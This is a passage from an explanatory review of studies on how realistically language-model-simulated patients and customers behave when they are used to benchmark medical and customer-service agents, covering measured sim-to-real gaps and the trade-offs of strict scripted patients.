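| No technical difficulties, such as delays | 4.39 | 3.79 | Yes |

The difference in script adherence could easily be due to chance. The paper also reports the same two averages for the coherence of the dialogue, but with a different test result, so one of the pairs may be a copying error. These scores are students' impressions, and a student taking a history can notice a contradiction but can't tell without the case record whether the patient invented or left out details.

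The volunteers had some training but no medical background, and they were not professional standardised patients. (The paper gives their number as eight in one place and ten in another.) The text interface also hid their voices, faces and gestures, which would give an actor the greatest advantage over a program. The students may also have recognised AIPatient by its quick replies, which they praised in interviews. The study suggests that AIPatient is at least as convincing as an amateur who has to type, but it did not compare AIPatient with a professional in the room or with someone who is actually ill.

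### How simulated patients talk

Students' ratings also don't show what makes a simulated patient sound artificial. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, looked for measurable differences between language models and people, using 21 transcripts of people playing patients with respiratory complaints. They turned each transcript into a patient profile, then gave ten models the clinician's original lines one at a time. This produced 1,095 cases where a model and a person answered the same line.

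The people averaged 12.9 words per turn. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close, but Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 36.0 and the older Mixtral 8x7B averaged 89.7. Every model used fewer interjections and fillers than the people, who averaged 1.12 per turn. The models also expressed more fear, disgust and sadness, whereas more than two thirds of the people's replies were emotionally neutral.

Every model's replies were also closer in meaning to the clinician's question than the people's replies. On one measure of similarity, the people scored 0.597 and the models between 0.665 and 0.730. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues treat this as a departure from human conversation, but a strict benchmark requires something very similar, that the patient answer only the current question. Part of the gap may come from phrasing, since "No, I haven't had a fever" is closer to the question than "Nope".

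The comparison has two weaknesses. The human reference was a set of performances, so a model could match it and still differ from real patients. The clinician's lines were also fixed, so if a model answered differently from the person, the clinician's next line might not follow. This would make the model's dialogue seem less natural than it would with a live doctor.

Real patients are often vague, too. In *Think Like a Doctor*, Won, Kook and Jo (2026) adapted PatientSim, the simulator of emergency patients described earlier, by telling it to be less specific about where a symptom is, what it feels like, when it began, how long it lasts and what makes it better or worse. Under these instructions, the bus driver might say that his chest feels funny and leave the doctor to find out that it hurts on the right when he breathes in.

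Three physicians then compared the two versions of the patient in 41 dialogues. Each dialogue was the same up to the last reply, and the physicians compared the original reply with a vaguer one without knowing which was which. They judged the vaguer patient more realistic in 46.3 per cent of comparisons and the original in 24.4 per cent, and rated the rest as comparable.

The physicians hardly agreed with one another, however. At least two of the three gave the same verdict in 70 per cent of cases, which sounds high. But if each had chosen at random at the overall rates, the chance that all three would differ is

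6 × 0.463 × 0.244 × 0.293 ≈ 0.20,

so at least two would have agreed in about 80 per cent of cases. Won and colleagues report a kappa near zero and suggest that physicians were unsure about cases outside their specialty. The trial is a hint that doctors find vagueness realistic, and it tested only one reply at a time.

The patient was vague but stayed faithful to its record. Annotators checked 265 turns and found that only 0.75 per cent contradicted the profile. But two physicians who read ten whole dialogues noticed that some patients suggested their own diagnosis, for example by saying "it seems related to my previous clot problem". Won and colleagues had deliberately allowed articulate patients to do this, because real patients do. In a benchmark with a strict disclosure rule, the same sentence would count as leakage.

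### One average patient, many times over

A simulated patient can be convincing in every conversation and still be unrealistic as one of a group. *The Average Patient* shows this by comparing 17 models with people who had the same total score on a questionnaire. On the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, for instance, each of the nine answers runs from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day". For two people with the same total, the study measures variety as the expected difference between their answers,

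D = E[|X₁ − X′₁| + … + |X₉ − X′₉|],

where X and X′ are the two sets of answers. Suppose both totals are 9. If one person answers 1 to everything and the other answers 3 to three questions and 0 to six, the difference is 12. If both answer 1 to everything, it is zero.

Simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real respondents with the same total scores. At PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24, simulated patients reported all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts in at least 99 per cent of responses, compared with about half of real respondents. Larger models, added biographies and longer reasoning did not remove the pattern.

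People who pretend to be ill don't avoid the answer "not at all" as much as the models do. In one experiment, students pretended for money that an injury had left them with post-traumatic symptoms. They answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as students who really had been injured and had the same total scores. For models playing an injured student, the figure was at most 0.37. Only 39 students pretended, so the 0.90 is uncertain, but even the low end of its 95 per cent interval is 0.75.

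An adherence audit would probably pass all these simulated patients, because a stated severity doesn't rule out having every symptom. The harm comes when they are used to test an interviewer. Among patients given a real person's answers as their role, about 19 per cent of symptoms were absent. An interviewer that assumed every symptom was present would therefore be correct on about 81 per cent of symptoms, compared with 96 to 98 per cent for the study's interviewer. Among patients told only how severe their depression was, almost no symptom was absent, so an interviewer that made this assumption would look just as good as the study's.

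Giving each simulated patient a real set of answers restored between half and two thirds of the missing variety. This changes the role specification, but the model still has to play the role, which suggests that much of the problem lay in what the specification left out.

### Replacing simulated users with people

None of these comparisons shows whether a benchmark would give different results with real people. The largest tests of that come from customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 airline and retail tasks, using the same agent for both. The table compares the people with GPT-4o playing the customer.

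| Share of the customer's turns that | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Are short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Are polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Switch to another approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

For each behaviour, the similarity between a simulator's rate M and the human rate H is

2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100.

GPT-4o's politeness therefore scores 2 × 15.3 / 64.3 × 100 ≈ 48 out of 100. An overall index combines such scores with task outcomes and customers' ratings of the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0 on this index, while comparing separate groups of people with one another gave 92.7. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike.

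The agent completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. It scored higher with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. It scored lower with the four models trained specially to imitate users, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following instructions. One of the four sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. A simulator that fails at its role can therefore lower the agent's score, bringing it closer to the score with people or below it.

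Making a simulator more human is also hard. When Zhou and colleagues wrote their findings into a prompt for GPT-5-mini, some of its habits became more human, but its overall index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

*Lost in Simulation* found errors in both directions. The researchers sorted retail tasks by how often an agent had completed them with a simulated customer over five attempts. They chose three tasks at each of six levels, from never to always, and gave them to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Their measure of error is

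Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with people and with simulated customers at level i, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. For Americans it came to 15.1 percentage points. The overall success rates hide most of this, at 45.2 per cent with Americans and 50 per cent, by construction, with the simulated customer. On tasks that the agent had never completed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8 per cent of people. On tasks it had completed three times out of five, it succeeded with 39.0 per cent.

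Some of this error would have appeared even with a perfect simulator. A task that failed five times out of five may have failed by chance, and its success rate can only rise on another try. This effect can't explain the differences between groups, because they all worked from the same set of tasks. The agent succeeded with 50.6 per cent of Standard American English speakers and 39.4 per cent of African American Vernacular English speakers, and the simulated customer predicted the second group's results less well.

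The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people playing customers. The customer was to blame for 40.0 per cent of the failures in simulation and 62.2 per cent of those with people. By this measure, the people kept to their roles less well than the language model did. But, as in the study by Zhou and colleagues, they were following written instructions. Real customers have no instructions to misread, so these people may have made mistakes that real customers would not.

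Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to clinical settings. The best-known medical evidence is the HELPMed study by Bean and colleagues, in which language models did far worse when people used them than when the models worked alone. This shows that a model's medical knowledge can fail to reach users in conversation. A good simulated patient should also lower a model's score, so this finding alone isn't evidence against simulated patients. Judging the simulator requires comparing its results with those of people on the same cases.

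### Psychiatrists who decided what the doctor had earned

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* made that comparison with psychiatrists playing the patients. The 32 psychiatrists played 60 cases, each taking the same part once with an agent trained on simulated patients and once with the model it started from.

After each message, the psychiatrist playing the patient judged whether the agent had built enough trust and asked a precise enough question to be told the next important fact, such as how an earlier treatment had worked. No short program could check this rule. Because it depends on personal judgement, two psychiatrists might release the same fact at different points. Having one person play the patient in both consultations of a pair kept this variation from favouring either model.

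The researchers then ran the same 60 cases with simulated patients and compared the trained agent's advantage across three settings. The table gives this advantage as the average difference in score within a pair, divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

| Patient | Scorer | Advantage of the trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist | Psychiatrist | 0.71 |
| Psychiatrist | LLM judge | 1.48 |
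| Patient agent | LLM judge | 2.11 |

The trained agent did better in every setting, but its advantage looked about three times as large in simulation. Changing the judge accounts for more of the increase than changing the patient. With the same LLM judge, replacing the psychiatrists with patient agents raised the average gain from 0.21 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gains with the simulated patients also didn't predict which cases the training had helped with. Across cases, the gains in the two settings had a correlation of only 0.14, which is compatible with no relation.

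The trained agent's interviews took a median of 16 turns with simulated patients and 60 with psychiatrists, while the original model's took 8 with both. The agent may have learned how to get facts out of the particular simulator it had trained on. The two settings also used different interfaces, and the study did not separate the effect of the interface from that of the patient.

The psychiatrists were also imperfect stand-ins for patients. According to the study, they may have presented their symptoms in an overly structured, textbook way. It is hard to ramble like a real patient when you know which facts matter to a diagnosis.

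### What a strict patient is good for

An unrealistic patient can still make a good test. If the simulated bus driver always answers an allergy question correctly and never mentions his hives otherwise, a doctor agent that orders the contrast scan without knowing about them must not have asked. A real patient might have forgotten the hives even when asked. A developer fixing the doctor agent needs to know which happened, and a patient that follows strict rules makes that easy to find out.

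A strict patient also gives every doctor the same case, as in a human exam. If one doctor meets a talkative bus driver and another meets a forgetful one, any difference in their scores is partly luck, and averaging that out takes many more consultations.

These advantages make simulated patients more useful for comparing doctors than for predicting what would happen in a clinic. In the psychiatric study, results from simulated patients correctly showed which agent was better but misestimated the size of the difference. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

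Designers can also write human failings into the role. The bus driver's specification could say that he forgets the hives unless the doctor mentions scans or dye, and that he first gives the wrong day when asked when his breathlessness began. An auditor could check whether the agent followed both rules, and every doctor would face the same lapses. MedDialBench's scripted patients work like this, although its designers chose the misbehaviour to put doctors under stress. Making such a test representative would require data from real consultations on how often patients forget an allergy or get a date wrong.
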